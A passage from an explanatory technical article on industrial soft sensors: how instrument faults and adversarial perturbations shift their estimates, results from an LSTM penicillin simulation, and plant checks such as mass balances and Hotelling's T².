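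A constant thermometer error shifts a linear model's estimate by a constant amount, so plants can remove the shift by adjusting the model's constant term to match laboratory results. Siang and colleagues explain that plants usually filter this adjustment to avoid disturbing the controller. If the filter closes half of the remaining gap with each laboratory result, an error of 0.4 percentage points falls to 0.2 after one result and 0.1 after two. With one sample per eight-hour shift, reaching 0.1 takes at least 16 hours. A neural network's response to the same thermometer error can vary with the operating point, so a correction that is right at one point may be wrong at another.

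Tests on recorded data miss errors that pass through a control loop. For example, a controller may hold a column at 100 °C using a thermometer that starts to read 1 °C too high. The controller cools the column until the reading returns to 100 °C. The soft sensor receives the same temperature reading as before, but the column is now at 99 °C and its product may have changed. Adding 1 °C to a recorded reading does not reproduce this error, because the recorded process cannot respond.

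### What instrument faults do to estimates

Liu, Ni and Wang (2024), in *A Fault-Tolerant Soft Sensor Algorithm Based on Long Short-Term Memory Network*, tested faults in a simulation of penicillin production. Their models estimate the penicillin concentration from 15 process variables. They trained the models on 500 batches and tested them on another 200, with faults only in the dissolved oxygen sensor. The faults were a sudden offset of 10% of the sensor's normal fluctuation and a gradual drift. They chose these faults because sudden spikes and stuck readings are easier to detect.

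All four models in the table use LSTMs, and three of them also use quality measurements from earlier batches. The figures are RMSEs.

| Model | No fault | Offset | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process readings only | 0.0103 | 0.0114 | 0.0121 |
| Readings and past quality in one network | 0.0081 | 0.0103 | 0.0098 |
| Readings, with a weighted average of past quality | 0.0072 | 0.0075 | 0.0078 |
| Separate networks for readings and past quality | 0.0058 | 0.0062 | 0.0060 |

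The faults raised the RMSE by 4% to 27%. The model that combined readings and past quality in one network was affected most, although it was more accurate than the readings-only model in every column. The other two models that used past quality measurements were affected less, which may be because those measurements don't depend on the faulty sensor. A soft sensor's robustness depends on its inputs as well as the type of model.

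The estimates moved further than these increases suggest. If the shifts were unrelated to the existing errors, a 10% rise in the readings-only model's RMSE means the offset typically moved its estimate by about 0.005, nearly half the original RMSE. This is still a modest effect for a fairly large fault. If "normal fluctuation" means the sensor's whole range, the offset is 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, twice the budget in the silicon crystal study, though in only one of the 15 inputs. Liu, Ni and Wang did not compute an adversarial perturbation for the same models, so the experiment cannot show how much worse a coordinated change would be.

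Other researchers describe sensor faults as a more serious problem. Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Anomaly Data Preprocessing Technology for Deep Learning Soft Sensor Models*, write that sensor faults and missing values can severely compromise deep soft sensors. Yan, He and colleagues (2026) call sensor faults and degradation "highly challenging" for existing learning-based models. These statements do not necessarily contradict the penicillin results, because a moderate offset in one of 15 inputs is a milder test than a missing reading or several faults at once.

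### Combinations that the process would not produce

Because each input has a separate budget, a perturbation can break a mass balance. For a column that splits its feed into two products, the budgets might allow each of the three flowmeter readings to change by up to 1 tonne per hour. A perturbation can then raise the feed reading by 1 and lower both product readings by 1, leaving 3 tonnes per hour unaccounted for, even though a column in steady operation cannot lose material this way.

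Faulty flowmeters could still produce those readings. An instrument error changes the reading but not the process, so it generally breaks the relations between variables. A perturbation that the process could never produce is therefore realistic if several instruments could plausibly fail in that pattern without anyone noticing.

To detect instrument errors in a plant, Siang and colleagues recommend checking that mass and energy balances close. Weng, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe statistical monitoring with the squared prediction error and Hotelling's T². The first grows when readings depart from their usual correlations, and the second when they keep to those correlations but move unusually far from the average. Identifying the faulty instrument is harder than detecting an error, because the most common method can attribute the fault to healthy ones too.

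Such checks reduce the worst case but don't eliminate it. In the theory section, the output of the thermometer model with coefficients (4, −3) shifted by 0.7 when one reading rose by 0.1 and the other fell by 0.1. These changes make the readings disagree by 0.2, about 4.5 times the normal standard deviation of their difference. If a check rejects anything above three standard deviations and the readings agreed to begin with, the largest shift that passes is 0.5. The output of the model that averages the two thermometers shifts by at most 0.1 with or without the check.

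When a perturbation follows the usual correlations, a large shift in the prediction is harder to interpret. If both thermometers read 0.1 higher, comparing them cannot rule out a hotter column. A good model therefore has to respond, and the resulting error is a poor measure of its quality. A large shift from a perturbation that breaks the correlations is better evidence of spurious sensitivity, but weaker evidence of an error that would go unnoticed in a plant.

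### Attacks in service and the objection from simpler means

The silicon crystal, rotor and fuel injection experiments measured sensitivity on recorded data. They do not show that anyone has used gradients to attack a soft sensor in service.

A lack of public reports of such attacks would not prove much. Companies rarely publish details of their soft sensors, and a wrong estimate caused by an attack could look like ordinary drift until the next laboratory correction. The lack of reports could also reflect how few deep soft sensors are in use, even if those models are sensitive to attack. Lawrence and colleagues judge that soft sensing is the most widespread application of machine learning in the process industries, but most of the installed models may be simple. Siang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which over 90% of industrial soft sensors in Japan were linear. That figure is old, but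 they add that some plants would need costly upgrades to run a deep network.

An intruder who can alter plant readings does not need gradients to cause harm. Controllers and operators act on many of the same readings directly, so there are simpler methods than calculating how to mislead one estimate. This is a convincing objection to this line of research as far as security is concerned. An experiment that assumes access to every reading and to the model's gradients cannot show how likely an attack is, or whether an intruder would target the soft sensor.

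But the worst case is still useful as a measure of how far to trust an estimate. It covers every combination of errors within the budget, so an engineer doesn't have to predict which instruments will drift or in which direction. Wong and colleagues used it this way for fuel injection, with budgets based on observed noise. *A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning* (2023) uses adversarial examples in training as a substitute for faulty readings, because data covering every possible fault are hard to obtain. In tests on the Tennessee Eastman process and a real multiphase flow process, the model's accuracy did not fall significantly when sensors failed. The model's design also takes uncertainty into account, so the adversarial examples may not be the only reason for this result.

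This defence of the worst case depends on realistic budgets. If a proven upper bound on the shift is small compared with the margin in the product specification, instrument errors within the budget cannot push the estimate past that margin. But a large worst-case shift doesn't mean that such an error is likely, because it may require a specific combination of errors across many instruments. Neither result covers faults larger than the budget, such as a plugged pressure tap, so the plant still needs to check its instruments.
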